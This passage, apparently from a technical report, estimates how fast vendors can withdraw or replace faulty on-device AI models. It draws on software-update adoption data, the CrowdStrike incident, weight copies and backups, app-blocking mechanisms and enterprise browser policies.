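Of 100 million copies, about 17 million would still be faulty after a week. Ten million of those are on devices that never make contact, and nearly all the others are in the weekly group. After a month, just over 10 million would remain, and the number would barely fall after that.

More frequent checks help only at the beginning. If the daily group checked twice a day, the vendor would reach 63 per cent of copies on the first day instead of 47 per cent, but it would still have reached 90 per cent after a month.

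The model is much simplified. In it, one contact is enough to complete a withdrawal, although a real device may also have to download gigabytes or restart. The vendor offers the instruction to every device at once, and each device always stays in the same group. In practice, a phone on a fishing boat would move from the daily group to the "never" group when the boat left harbour.

Contacts aren't really random either. Windows computers checked for updates every 18 to 22 hours, according to *Planet Scale Software Updates* (Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues at Microsoft, 2006). Every computer that stayed on would therefore check within 22 hours of a release. With the same average interval of 20 hours, the formula predicts that only 67 per cent would have checked by then, so it underestimates how quickly a withdrawal reaches devices that are always online. It can overestimate the speed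 for devices that go offline together, such as the computers in a school closed for the summer.

Security researchers have used the same type of curve. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) applies it to security patches, with a rate of 1/144 per day, because about half of all vulnerabilities have half of their patches installed within roughly 100 days. *Security Implications of User Non-compliance Behavior to Software Updates* (2024) uses it for the time between an update's release and its installation. Both papers put all devices in a single group, so their curves assume that every device eventually gets the update. But the 2022 paper also notes that some systems may never be able to install a patch, which is why the model here includes a "never" group.

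### Why yearly upgrades are poor guides

The best-known adoption figures are for the annual releases of iOS and Android. According to Apple's figures in MacRumors' *How Popular is iOS 26?* (2026), 66 per cent of all iPhones had iOS 26 on 12 February 2026, which 9to5Mac calculated was 150 days after its release. By 7 June, 265 days after release, the share had reached 79 per cent, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026).

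Android's figures are much lower. Google released Android 16 on 10 June 2025, and on 1 December, almost six months later, it was on 7.5 per cent of devices (heise's *New numbers on version distribution*). In October 2026, 16 months after its release, Android 16 had reached 25.4 per cent. Android 17 was on 1 per cent four months after its release (IBTimes' *Android 17 Stuck on Just 1% of Phones Four Months After Launch* (2026)).

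If a faulty model took this long to withdraw, most copies would still be in use after a year. But much of the delay in these figures has causes that wouldn't affect a small correction.

Phone makers have to adapt each new version of Android for their own devices. Schoon reports in *Android 16 is on 7.5% of devices in latest distribution numbers update* that Samsung didn't release its first Android 16 update until September 2025, and that some smaller brands took until late in the year. A new Gemini Nano doesn't need a full system update, so this delay shouldn't apply to it.

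Apple also chooses how strongly to promote an upgrade. According to MacRumors, it released iOS 27 on 14 September 2026 but listed it under "Also Available" in Settings until 8 October, giving an iOS 26 update the more prominent place. Apple had no urgent reason to move everyone to iOS 27. It would presumably promote the upgrade more strongly if the old version contained a dangerous model.

People put off updates for reasons such as disliking a new design. They may care much less about new weights that leave the screen looking the same, if they notice them at all.

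The figures also include many devices that don't have an on-device language model. Apple Intelligence needs fairly recent hardware, so Apple's June figure of 86 per cent for iPhones introduced in the previous four years is a better guide. Google's count covers every device that contacts the Play Store within a seven-day period, including old phones that can't run Gemini Nano.

Yearly iOS adoption figures suggest what share of users a vendor would miss if it relied on them to upgrade. From iOS 8 to iOS 18, between 77 and 90 per cent of iPhones had the current version in late May or June, about nine months after its release, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 18 saw below average adoption despite Apple Intelligence*. Apple counts only devices that use the App Store on the day of the survey, so phones that people have stopped using don't explain the rest.

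### How fast smaller iPhone updates spread

A corrected Apple model is most comparable to a point release, a smaller system update such as iOS 26.4. Apple doesn't publish adoption figures for these updates, but companies whose analytics software runs inside other developers' apps do.

TelemetryDeck's *iOS Minor Versions Market Share in 2026* (2026) covers iPhones and iPads together. In the first half of May, more than 55 per cent of these devices had iOS 26.4. By the end of the month, iOS 26.5 had overtaken it with 47 per cent, and iOS 26.5 later reached almost 80 per cent. iOS 26.6 first appeared among the most used versions in the last week of July and had passed 60 per cent by early September. A new point release can therefore reach half of the devices within about six weeks, and possibly much sooner.

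Apple released iOS 27.2 on 26 October 2026, and by the end of that month TelemetryDeck found it on 8.4 per cent of devices. Another 31.9 per cent had iOS 27.0, so about a fifth of the devices on version 27 had the update within a few days. Some of them may have had a test version before the release.

Older figures allow a comparison between urgent and routine updates. Laziuk's *How Quickly Will Users Upgrade to iOS 14.5* used data from the analytics company Flurry on four releases around the start of 2021. The table gives the share of active iPhones that had each release.

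| Release | Main purpose | Share of iPhones |
|---|---|---|
| iOS 14.4.2 | Security fix | 35% in week 1, 58% in week 2 |
| iOS 14.4.1 | Security fix | 35% in week 2, 55% in week 3 |
| iOS 14.4 | 3 new features and 6 bug fixes | 39% in week 2, later about 70% |
| iOS 14.3 | 19 new features and 11 bug fixes | 57% in week 5 |

The release with the most new features took longest to spread. Laziuk suspected that Apple limits how many people it first prompts to update, especially when an update changes a lot. If so, Apple could speed up an urgent correction by prompting everyone immediately. Four releases are too few to separate the effect of Apple's prompting from that of people's willingness to install a security fix.

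Estimates also vary widely by source. In early January 2026, StatCounter, which analyses visits to websites, estimated that only 15 to 18 per cent of iPhones ran iOS 26, while TelemetryDeck estimated 55 to 60 per cent (Smartprix's *iOS 26 Adoption Nears 60% Four Months After Launch, Despite Conflicting Reports* (2026)). Apple's own figure about five weeks later was 66 per cent, which fits TelemetryDeck's estimate far better.

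### Automatic updates on computers

New versions spread faster when software updates without asking the user. In *Ninety percent updated in a week*, the developer popey (2023) described apps he published in the Snap store, which installs updates automatically on Linux computers. About half of an app's users had the new version within 24 hours and 90 per cent within a week, whether the app had ten users or a hundred thousand.

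These results are close to those in the invented example. Because popey could count only computers that were in use and in contact with the store, the comparison should exclude the 10 per cent of devices in the example that never make contact. For the remaining devices, the formula gives 52 per cent after one day and 92 per cent after seven. The match makes the assumed contact rates look reasonable for small automatic updates, but it doesn't prove the formula, since all the data come from one developer's apps.

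The public figures for Chrome are old. In 2009, Stefan Frei and Thomas Duebendorfer used Google's server logs, which record the version of each visiting browser, to measure how quickly people updated. After 21 days, 97 per cent of Chrome users and 85 per cent of Firefox users had the latest version, according to InternetNews' *Google Chrome wins browser updating race* (2009). A later study by Chitika Insights found that Chrome 22 reached 22 per cent of Chrome users in a day and 85 per cent in a week, while Chrome 21 took ten days to reach 85 per cent (The Next Web).

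Google has since moved Chrome to a two-week release cycle, according to *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*, so the next version comes out before the 21 days in the 2009 study would be over. An up-to-date study would have to measure how many people have a particular fix, in whichever version they received it.

The figures for Chrome browser updates may not apply to its model either. A separate program updates the browser. It checks for updates every five hours, even when Chrome is closed, according to Omaha Consulting's *Chromium Updater ("Omaha 4") Tutorial* (2025). The Component Updater, which delivers the model, works only while the browser is open. But unlike a browser update, a new model doesn't need a restart, so it is unclear whether model or browser updates spread faster.

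In the largest and oldest study of Windows updates, Gkantsidis and colleagues analysed a year of data from Microsoft's update servers, including billions of requests from about 300 million computers. In one three-day sample from January 2006, about 80 per cent of the internet addresses appeared on the first day. More than 90 per cent of the users they observed had installed every security patch.

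Those percentages leave out any computer that stayed off for all three days. Counting internet addresses also gives only a rough count of computers, since several computers can share an address and one laptop can use different addresses on different days. The 80 per cent figure counts computers that asked for updates, some of which may have installed them later or not at all. The study therefore supports the idea that most Windows computers in regular use check for updates within a day, but it can't show how quickly Phi Silica's monthly packages spread now.

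Small settings can spread faster than monthly packages, as the 24-hour figure for Known Issue Rollback suggests.

### The slowest devices

Some people keep using old versions of apps even when updates are automatic. In *Who's left behind?*, Rula, Richter and colleagues (2020) measured this for some 35,000 apps. They used logs from Akamai, a company whose servers deliver content for many other firms, and sampled about one request in 4,000 from April 2016 to January 2020. An app usually includes its name and version in each request, so they could work out when a version first appeared and how long people kept using it.

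On some platforms, up to 25 per cent of requests came from apps more than 100 days out of date, and nearly two-thirds of those (16 per cent of all requests) came from apps more than 300 days out of date. This pattern fits some devices updating very rarely or never much better than it fits all devices updating a little slowly.

The researchers counted requests rather than devices, so an app that contacts the servers constantly influences the result more than one that people open once a month. Outdated software was more common in less developed regions, but in every country at least 10 per cent of requests came from software more than three months out of date.

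The speed of a withdrawal also depends on which app contains the model. *The Attack of the Clones*, by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, studied vulnerable code shared by several programs and found that patching rates differed between them, according to the summary in *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019). Copies of the same faulty weights would probably disappear from some apps faster than from others.

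### What slows a rollout

The vendor first has to produce the correction. For security flaws that attackers are already using, Google aims to release a fix to Chrome's ordinary users within seven days. A new model could take longer if the vendor has to retrain it rather than republish an earlier one.

This stage can take months when several companies have to act in turn, as they do with Android security fixes. *Aftershock* (2026) followed fixes from the Linux kernel, the core software that Android is built on, to people's devices. In the eight cases where a patch arrived, it took more than 60 days, and in four of them it took more than 180. Most of the delay came between the fix reaching Google's shared version of the kernel and reaching Pixel phones. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (2024) examined flaws in phone chips and found a median of 71 days between a flaw's publication and an update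 for users. For 41 per cent of the flaws, it found no sign in any changelog that phone makers had ever fixed them.

New weights for Gemini Nano can avoid this chain, but a fix to the low-level software that runs the model on a phone's AI chip might have to go through it if that software comes with full system updates.

Vendors then usually release an update in stages. Google sends each new version of Chrome to a growing share of users and stops if it finds a critical bug, so most people never receive the faulty version. Releasing in stages also slows a withdrawal. If the vendor in the example offered its correction to another tenth of devices each day, the correction would reach about 51 per cent of copies after seven days instead of 83 per cent.

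Staging also means the vendor has to compare two risks. If the old model gives dangerous medical advice, leaving it in use for an extra week could hurt people, but if the corrected model crashes on certain phones, sending it to everyone at once would break all of those phones. Switching the feature off first would give the vendor time to test the replacement.

Waiting for a restart adds another delay, both for Finch settings and for new versions of Chrome. Someone who leaves Chrome open for weeks may have the correction on disk for most of that time without it taking effect. This may partly explain why Chrome 22 reached only 22 per cent of users on its first day.

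Some computers aren't online for long enough to install an update. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Says Windows May Need up to 8 Hours to Update* gives Microsoft's figures for Windows 10. Half of the devices on a version that Microsoft no longer serviced weren't connected for long enough to download and install updates in the background. The same was true of a quarter of the devices that were on a supported version but at least 60 days behind on security updates. Microsoft later explained that most updates finish in less than an hour, and that it recommended six connected hours to allow for computers that people use rarely, for a few minutes at a time, or on battery power.

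Connection costs matter most for large files. Apple recommends Wi-Fi for iPhone updates, and Rula and colleagues noted that people without it may not want to use their mobile data for one. A phone that uses only mobile data could therefore receive an instruction to switch off a feature but not the corrected model needed to restore it.

### A flag compared with a 4 GB model

Suppose a vendor has to reach 100 million devices, either with a 4-kilobyte settings file or with a new 4-gigabyte model.

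| | 4 KB flag | 4 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| Total data | 400 gigabytes | 400 petabytes |
| Average speed needed to send it all in one day | 37 megabits per second | 37 terabits per second |
| Average speed needed to send it all in 30 days | 1.2 megabits per second | 1.2 terabits per second |

A good home internet connection has enough bandwidth to send the flag to all 100 million devices in a day, ignoring the work of answering so many separate requests. Sending them the model in the same time would take a million times as much bandwidth. Large companies have worldwide delivery networks, but even they have good reason to spread a download that large over days or weeks.

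Vendors can reduce the load on their servers by keeping copies of the file closer to users. Gkantsidis and colleagues estimated that the caches internet providers already had in 2006 could cut the load on Microsoft's servers by 25 to 35 per cent, and that caches at every provider could handle almost all requests for an update. With a reduction of 25 to 35 per cent, the vendor's servers would still have to send 260 to 300 petabytes.

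Microsoft's other method was to send only the differences between the old and new files. For one large Windows update, this reduced the average file from 73 to 33 kilobytes. This method doesn't help with Gemini Nano in Chrome, because every update is a complete new file.

Size also affects how many contacts succeed. Suppose each device in the earlier example can accept the flag at every contact, but has Wi-Fi and enough free space for the model at only one contact in three. Its rate of successful contacts is then a third as high for the model as for the flag.

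| Days | Devices with the flag | Devices with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 21% |
| 7 | 83% | 69% |
| 30 | 90% | 85% |

The vendor could therefore switch the feature off on most devices in the first week and restore it on each one when the new model arrives. In this example, 14 per cent of all devices would have the feature off and not yet have the new model after seven days.

### The CrowdStrike fault of July 2024

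A faulty update can spread in minutes and take days to repair. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to Windows computers that used its Falcon software. An error in the file made Windows crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million computers.

Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty file protected computers that hadn't yet downloaded it. Many of the others crashed every time they started, before they could fetch the correction. Staff often had to go to each machine, start it in recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they might first have to find its recovery key. CrowdStrike's chief executive said on 25 July, six days after the fault, that more than 97 per cent of the company's Windows sensors were working again.

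In the formula, the crash moved millions of computers from a group in constant contact with the vendor to one that made no contact until a person intervened. The file had spread quickly because it was small, installed automatically and went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike said afterwards that it would release such files in stages. A vendor would also want a flag that switches off a dangerous model to be small and install automatically.

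Faulty weights alone are much less likely to stop a computer from starting. An error in the software that fetches or runs the model is a greater danger, because it could also block the correction. Chrome has some protection against this because its separate updater can repair the browser even if Chrome won't open, as Omaha Consulting explains.

### Measured speeds by channel

The table lists the measured speeds for each channel. An empty cell means there is no usable figure. The Snap store doesn't deliver any of the models discussed here, but it offers the clearest measurement of small automatic updates.

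| Channel | Time to half of copies | Time to 90% of copies | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome remote flag (Finch) | | | Only the checking interval is public |
| Chrome's on-device model | | | None |
| Chrome browser version | 1 to 7 days | 1 to 3 weeks | Weak: studies from 2009 and of Chrome 22, before the two-week cycle |
| Gemini Nano through AICore | | | None |
| App or AI pack through Google Play | | | One practitioner's estimate that an app release takes a week or more |
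| Yearly Android version | More than 16 months for Android 16 | | Good: Google's count of active devices, but a poor guide to model updates |
| iOS point release | 2 to 6 weeks | | Fair: two analytics companies, with few exact release dates |
| Yearly iOS version | Less than 5 months for iOS 26 | More than 265 days for iOS 26 | Good: Apple's count of devices using the App Store |
| Windows remote flag (Known Issue Rollback) | Less than 1 day | | Fair: Microsoft's account of one case in 2020 |
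| Phi Silica and other Windows AI components | | | None: the 2006 study measured requests for ordinary updates |
| Snap store, for comparison | About 1 day | About 1 week | Fair: one developer's apps |

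## Which copies a withdrawal does not reach

In the invented example of 100 million copies, 10 million were on devices that never contacted the vendor. Real devices drop out of contact for different reasons, and whether the vendor can regain control depends largely on the reason. A laptop left in a cupboard for a year will usually get the corrected model soon after it goes back online, but a model file that its owner saved separately will stay the same however often the laptop connects.

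### Devices that stay offline

A withdrawal fails at the first step if the device has no connection. Some devices are offline for a few weeks, such as a phone on a fishing boat. Others stay offline permanently because their owners keep them off every network, as with some computers that run laboratory instruments.

A device that has never been online normally has no model from Google or Apple, because Chrome, AICore and Apple's MobileAsset download their models after setup. But a new Copilot+ PC could have Phi Silica before it ever connects, because Microsoft describes the model as shipping with Windows, according to Notebookcheck.

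When a device reconnects, the vendor usually regains control of it. The vendor's server offers the latest version, so the device doesn't have to install every update it missed. Expired security certificates and retired servers can cause problems after a long absence, but they don't necessarily stop updates. For example, the certificates that most Windows computers use to check their start-up software began to expire in June 2026. Microsoft says that computers without the new certificates will still start normally and install standard updates.

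Vendors can't distinguish an offline laptop in daily use at a remote research station from one that its owner threw away. A vendor could count the devices that once reported having the model and have since stopped connecting. That count would include many discarded devices and omit any computer that came with the model and never connected.

### People who put off updates

A device can also be online and still not receive the new model because its user has paused updates. Microsoft's *Your Windows update experience just got updated* (April 2026) announced that users could pause updates for up to 35 days and renew the pause as many times as they liked, so a user who keeps renewing can avoid updates indefinitely. Updates resume automatically if the user does nothing, according to Microsoft's *Pause updates in Windows*.

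It is less clear whether a pause stops updates to AI models. Microsoft's *One restart a month for Windows updates* (2026) lists AI components among the updates that Windows installs as soon as they are available, without waiting for the monthly restart. Microsoft says a pause holds back updates that might require a restart, and a new version of Phi Silica may not require one. But Phi Silica needs the latest cumulative update, which a pause holds back. A user who pauses in early December would therefore probably stop getting new versions of the model once that month's cumulative update came out.

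An iPhone user who puts off a system update normally keeps the old model. By contrast, turning off Chrome's "On-device AI" switch deletes the weights as well as stopping their updates, so a user who refuses new models that way doesn't keep a faulty one. Employers and schools can hold back updates on many computers at once.

In all these cases the vendor regains control when the user accepts updates again. Neither Apple nor Microsoft publishes how many people are refusing updates. The Akamai study found many apps that were more than 100 days out of date, but its logs didn't show whether people had refused an update or ignored it.

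### Windows 11 24H2 after October 2026

When a vendor stops supporting a version of its software, a user can install every update offered and still have a faulty model. Users of the Home and Pro editions of Windows 11 24H2 have been in this position since 13 October 2026. The Enterprise and Education editions get updates until 12 October 2027 (Huculak, 2026, *Windows 11 24H2 is no longer supported. Here's what to do*). The November security update was the first to exclude 24H2 Home and Pro (Mynavi News, 2026, *Windows 11、11月更新プログラムで何が変わる？*).

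A Copilot+ PC running an unsupported edition of Windows will probably stay on the last version of Phi Silica it received. Microsoft probably can't switch Windows features remotely on that PC either, because it offers Known Issue Rollback only for supported versions of Windows.

In an emergency, Microsoft could make an exception and let Home and Pro computers install the corrected package. The package would already exist, because Microsoft still has to maintain Phi Silica for the Enterprise edition of 24H2.

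Most owners can easily get back into support. Versions 24H2, 25H2 and 26H2 share the same underlying code, so moving to 26H2 takes a small package and one restart, according to Clubic's *Windows 11 26H2 est officiellement disponible pour tous les PC compatibles*. Microsoft's *End of servicing statement*, written about the older version 22H2, says that Windows Update automatically starts upgrading consumer devices that have passed the end of support. In January 2026, Windows Latest's *Microsoft's 2026 end of support wave includes Windows 11 24H2* reported that Microsoft would do the same for 24H2.

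The computers still on 24H2 are therefore probably those that are rarely online, those whose owners have paused updates or blocked the upgrade, and those Microsoft is holding back because of a known compatibility problem. Microsoft hasn't said how many computers remain on 24H2.

Older versions of Windows show how long people can keep using unsupported software. StatCounter found Windows 10 on 27.77 per cent of Windows computers in September 2026, eleven months after Microsoft ended ordinary support for it, down from 43.78 per cent a year earlier, according to CNews' *Microsoft «убила» Windows 10, чтобы озолотиться на Windows 11* (2026). Hale's *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (2026) reports another count that put the share at 16.9 per cent in July. Windows 7 had about a quarter of Windows installations when its support ended in 2020 and still had 9.6 per cent after three years of paid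 extensions, according to TechRadar's *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11*.

These figures probably exaggerate what will happen with 24H2. Many Windows 10 computers don't meet the hardware requirements for Windows 11, and some of their owners pay Microsoft for extra security updates. A computer that runs 24H2 can normally be updated to 26H2 for free.

An Android phone that no longer gets system updates may be easier to reach than an unsupported Windows computer, because Google can update AICore and Gemini Nano separately from the operating system. An iPhone that can't install the newest iOS will get a corrected model only if Apple includes it in an update for the older version.

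### Backups and disk images

A backup that includes a model preserves it as it was that day. A disk image, which copies a whole drive, also preserves the operating system and its settings. The model can't run while it is in storage, but it can return if the backup is restored after a withdrawal has finished. A school might withdraw a faulty model from its laptops in March and bring it back in September by restoring the laptops from a January image.

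Connecting those laptops to the internet would normally fix the problem if the vendor's instruction is still in force. A replacement usually stays in force because the update server keeps offering the newest version to any device with an older one. A deletion command is less dependable. If the vendor sent it in March and then took it down, a laptop restored in September would never receive it.

Phone backups are less likely to restore a withdrawn model. Android's automatic cloud backup allows each app only 25 MB, far too little for a language model. An iPhone backup, however, can include large files that an app saves among the user's documents, unless the developer excludes them.

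Windows installation files are a more likely source of old models because they include the AI components by default. A technician who keeps last year's file therefore still has the models that came with it. The November update added Cloud rebuild, which reinstalls Windows using files downloaded from Windows Update. A computer rebuilt this way would presumably get fairly recent models, but Microsoft is releasing the feature gradually, according to Mynavi News.

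No figures seem to exist for how many backups contain a language model. Vendors would have little way of knowing, since a backup on an external drive transmits nothing until someone restores it.

### Weights copied out of a vendor's folder

Users can also copy a system model's weights, and a withdrawal would miss those copies just as it missed the student's renamed file in the earlier example. Chrome stores its model in a folder that people found and deleted by hand during the dispute in May, so they could presumably have copied the model too.

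The digital signatures on these files reveal changes but don't prevent copying. Only encryption would keep the contents secret.

A copied model may still be hard to use. The vendor's runtime, safety filters and adapters are often separate files, and another runtime has to support the format of the weights. But if one person solves these problems and posts a converted version online, others can use it without having had the original.

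Nobody knows how many copies like this exist. The vendor's installation count covers only the official model, and a user who makes a copy has no reason to report it.

### How open-weight models reach phones and laptops

After a developer publishes a model's weights on a hosting site such as Hugging Face, other people quantize them to several sizes and convert them to the formats that popular runtimes use. A user installs a local model app and downloads a model from its list. The app includes a runtime, so the model then works without an internet connection.

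On phones, Google's AI Edge Gallery does this for Gemma 4, and independent apps such as PocketPal AI offer models from several developers. Ollama and LM Studio are popular on laptops. Other model families, including Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi, also have models small enough for ordinary computers. By the size formula given earlier, a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 GB at 4 bits, which fits in a typical laptop's memory. A model with 30 billion takes about 15 GB, which is too much for a laptop with 16 GB of memory because the operating system and other programs need memory too.

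Such apps are becoming easier to build now that Apple's framework accepts other companies' models. Apple also links to open-source packages for adding on-device models.

If the imaginary vendor had the hosting site remove version 7 and published version 8 there, people who already had version 7 would keep it. Version 8 might appear in the app as a separate entry, and some users would download it and keep both. Reconnecting a laptop to the internet would not delete version 7, because no program on the laptop checks for instructions from the vendor.

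The app's developer is in a better position because it could release an update that warns people about version 7, refuses to load it or deletes it from the app's own storage. But the app would have to recognise the file. If four people had each published version 7 in five sizes, there would be 20 different files, each with its own digital fingerprint. People also retrain open models for particular purposes and publish the results under new names. Some of those models would still drop the word "not", and the developer could find out which only by testing them.

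### What download figures show

The download counts that hosting sites publish are a poor guide to how many copies of a model survive.

A download count includes people who tried a model once and deleted it, people who downloaded it again after buying a new computer, and automated systems that fetch a fresh copy for every test. Many downloads also go to data centres, not phones or laptops. But the count leaves out copies that people pass on to friends or download from another site. A company might also download a model once and install it on a thousand laptops.

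The uncertainty is large even without those extra copies. Take a model with 10 million downloads and two sets of invented assumptions:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads by people, not automated systems | 2 million | 8 million |
| Downloads per person | 2 | 1 |
| People who got the model | 1 million | 8 million |
| Share who still have it | 20% | 60% |
| Surviving copies | 200,000 | 4.8 million |

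The same download figure could therefore mean 200,000 surviving copies or nearly 5 million. Hugging Face's model pages also show the past month's downloads by default, so a model that was popular last year can have a low figure now even though many people still have copies.

Download figures are more useful for measuring how many new copies people are getting. If a site takes a model down and downloads of its converted versions also fall, fewer people are probably getting it. Installation figures for a local model app can show roughly how many people could run such models on their phones, but not which models they chose.

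### Blocking the app

Google and Apple can't normally instruct a phone to delete a particular open-weight model, but they can act against the app that runs it.

| Action | Effect on the installed app | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the app from a store | Usually keeps working | None |
| Disable it with Google Play Protect | Won't open | They stay on the phone |
| Remove it with Google Play Protect | Disappears from the phone | The phone deletes those in the app's private storage, but not copies in shared folders |
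| Revoke its Apple signing certificate | Stops opening once the device learns of the change | They stay on the device |
| Revoke its Apple notarisation | The Mac refuses to open it | They stay on the Mac |

Play Protect scans apps from any source, including sideloaded ones, and can warn about a harmful app, disable it or remove it. It works only on devices with Google's services, and users can turn its scanning off.

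Apple requires a signing certificate to identify an app's developer. In January 2019, Apple revoked a certificate that Facebook had used to distribute a data-collecting app outside the App Store. Facebook's internal apps used the same certificate, so they stopped working on its employees' iPhones until Apple restored Facebook's access a day later. Apple could therefore disable apps already installed on phones, but it couldn't disable one without affecting the others that shared its certificate. It probably also couldn't have disabled the apps on a phone that stayed offline.

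Notarisation is an automated malware check for Mac software distributed outside the App Store. If Apple later finds that an app is malicious, it can revoke the approval, and Macs that receive this information block the app. But a Mac owner can build an open-source runtime from its published code, and programs people compile for their own use don't need Apple's approval.

Blocking an app works best on an iPhone, where other apps normally can't read its files. If the model is in the blocked app's private storage, the user may have no easy way to open it with another app. On a laptop, the weights are often in an ordinary folder, so the user only has to install another compatible runtime to keep running the model.

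Blocking a local model app would also cut its users off from every other model it runs. There may be hundreds of these, most of them with nothing wrong. Google and Apple designed these controls mainly for malware, and it is doubtful that either would block an otherwise legitimate app because one model gave bad medical advice.

Antivirus software could act on the weights directly, because it can recognise a known file by its fingerprint. Microsoft says Windows installs new detection data for Microsoft Defender as soon as it is available, so in principle Microsoft could distribute the fingerprint of a dangerous model this way. There is no public evidence that it has done this for a language model, and the fingerprint wouldn't match a version that someone had quantized differently.

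### Android's developer verification

Google is also beginning to require Android developers to verify their identity and register the apps they distribute. As of December 2026, the requirement applies to participating app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, where it took effect on 30 September. It covers certified devices with Android 7 or later, according to Keverenge (2026), *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*.

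Google will extend Android developer verification to every country from January 2027. Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026) reports that the global release will begin with seven distributors, including Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store and Xiaomi, and expand over the following months to all sources, including websites and open-source app collections.

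People will still be able to install unregistered apps. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google offers experienced users an "advanced flow" with several steps and a 24-hour wait. People can also install the apps from a computer with a developer tool. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 authorised devices without paying a fee or showing government identification.

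The advanced flow currently lets users install apps from unregistered developers, though the campaign Keep Android Open describes the rule as a block on every such app, "with no opt-out". Cybernews' *Google faces backlash over Android lockdown plans* reports the campaign's argument that Google delivers this flow through Google Play Services and could restrict or remove it without a new version of Android. If so, Google could later make it much harder to install a local model app from an unregistered developer.

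Google's *Android developer verification* says that apps must be registered "in order to be installed and updated", but doesn't say that phones will remove unregistered apps they already have. A withdrawal under this rule would mostly limit new installations. Someone with an unregistered local model app could presumably keep using it and its models.

The rule could even delay a correction. If a small developer hasn't registered an app that contains a faulty model, people may be unable to install the fixed version of the app in the usual way. The faulty model would stay on their phones unless the app could download new weights from the developer's server.

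Google says that registered apps account for over 99 per cent of Android installations. That figure covers all kinds of app, and local model apps may be more common among unregistered apps, since many are open-source projects that people share outside the main stores. Google also learns from registration who published an app, but not which models its users have downloaded.

### Tying weights to one device

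A vendor could make copied weights useless elsewhere by encrypting them with the help of a key that never leaves the device's hardware. Many phones and computers have a protected chip, or a protected area of the main chip, that can hold such a key. A typical design would work like this:

1. The vendor encrypts the model once, with a model key.
2. The device creates its own pair of keys, keeps the private one in protected hardware and sends the public one to the vendor.
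3. The vendor uses that public key to encrypt the model key and sends back the result, which only this device can open.
4. When the user needs the model, the device recovers the model key and decrypts the weights into memory.

If someone copied the encrypted file to another laptop, that laptop couldn't recover the model key. A backup restored on the original device might still work, but on a new device it would need a new key from the vendor, which could refuse to issue one for a withdrawn model.

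Apple lets developers encrypt the models in their apps. The device fetches a decryption key from Apple's servers the first time it loads the model and can then use the model offline. Encryption protects the file, but it doesn't let the vendor stop a device that already has the key from running the model.

Sharing one model key lets all 100 million devices download the same 4 GB file from nearby caches. Only the small encrypted keys differ, and at 500 bytes each they would total 50 gigabytes. However, anyone who extracts the model key from one device can decrypt every copy of that version. Encrypting the whole model separately for each device would avoid this, but no two files would be the same, so caches would be useless and the vendor's servers would have to send all 400 petabytes.

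Decryption also takes time and memory. Decrypting a 4 GB model at 2 GB per second would add two seconds to its loading time. The delay could be more noticeable with a design like Apple's 20-billion-parameter model, because the device would have to decrypt each part of the weights when reading it from flash storage.

Some of the other drawbacks would affect users. Replacing a laptop's main circuit board could destroy the private key, and the owner would then need to contact the vendor before using the model again. Independent researchers would find it harder to examine the weights for faults. Owners of older devices without suitable hardware would get either a less protected copy of the model or none.

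Even the strongest version has the same weakness as an expiring permission, since a skilled user might copy the decrypted weights from memory. Protected memory can make this much harder, but only if the AI chip also supports it.

None of this would help with a model whose developer has already published the weights. An app could encrypt its own copy of Gemma 4, but the user could download the same model unencrypted.

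## What employers and schools can control

An employer or school can often remove or disable an AI model on the devices it manages without the vendor's help. It can also stop the vendor from withdrawing a model from those devices. To manage a device, the organisation enrols it in a management service, such as Microsoft Intune, the Google Admin console or Apple Business. The service sends settings, called policies, to the device, and the user normally can't change them. On Windows, an older system called Group Policy does the same for computers that belong to an organisation's network.

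### Chrome and Edge

The most powerful control is a Chrome policy called GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings. If an administrator sets it to 1, Chrome deletes Gemini Nano and doesn't download it again. According to Google's *Managing generative AI in the browser with Chrome Enterprise* (2025), administrators can apply Chrome's AI policies to particular users, to teams or to everyone. A hospital with 5,000 laptops could remove a faulty model from all of them before Google had a corrected version. But it would also lose the part of Chrome's scam detection that uses the local model.

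The US Department of Defense already requires this setting. Under its checklist for Chrome on Windows, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Google Chrome Current Windows Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2025), inspectors must open chrome://policy and confirm that the value is 1. The policy is a Chrome setting that Windows only stores, although Windows Central's *Windows 11 can block Google Chrome's 4GB AI model from reinstalling itself* described it a year later as a new Windows 11 setting.

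An employee whose model disappears may not know whether the employer removed it. Li (2026) reported in *The LLM has suddenly become unavailable (Version 148.0.7778.168 (Official Build) (arm64))* that the model had vanished from Chrome during development work. Another developer suspected the policy, but the cause was Li's own "On-device AI" switch, which was off although Li didn't remember touching it. Li turned it on, called create() and got the model back. A Google engineer suggested that Google might have released the new switch in the wrong state, which would mean it had accidentally withdrawn the model from some people.

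Edge has a policy with the same name. According to Microsoft's *Settings for GenAI local foundational model*, a value of 1 blocks downloads and deletes an installed model, and the change takes effect without a restart. To apply this setting, an administrator has to *enable* the policy and then choose "Do not download model". Disabling the policy restores the default, under which Edge downloads the model automatically. An organisation that uses both browsers has to set the policy separately in each.

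Two other Chrome policies are weaker. Turning off ComponentUpdatesEnabled blocks downloads but presumably leaves an installed model in place. GenAiDefaultSettings sets a default for all of Chrome's generative AI features, including future ones, and can disable them. Google doesn't say it deletes the weights, and it doesn't override a policy the administrator has set for an individual feature.

### Apple Intelligence

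Apple's documented controls disable features, and Apple doesn't say that any of them deletes a model. Since version 26.4, administrators have used a configuration called com.apple.configuration.intelligence.settings. Apple's *IntelligenceSettings* lists its keys, including AllowWritingTools, AllowGenmoji, AllowImagePlayground and separate AllowSummary keys for Mail and Safari. Setting a key to false blocks the corresponding feature.

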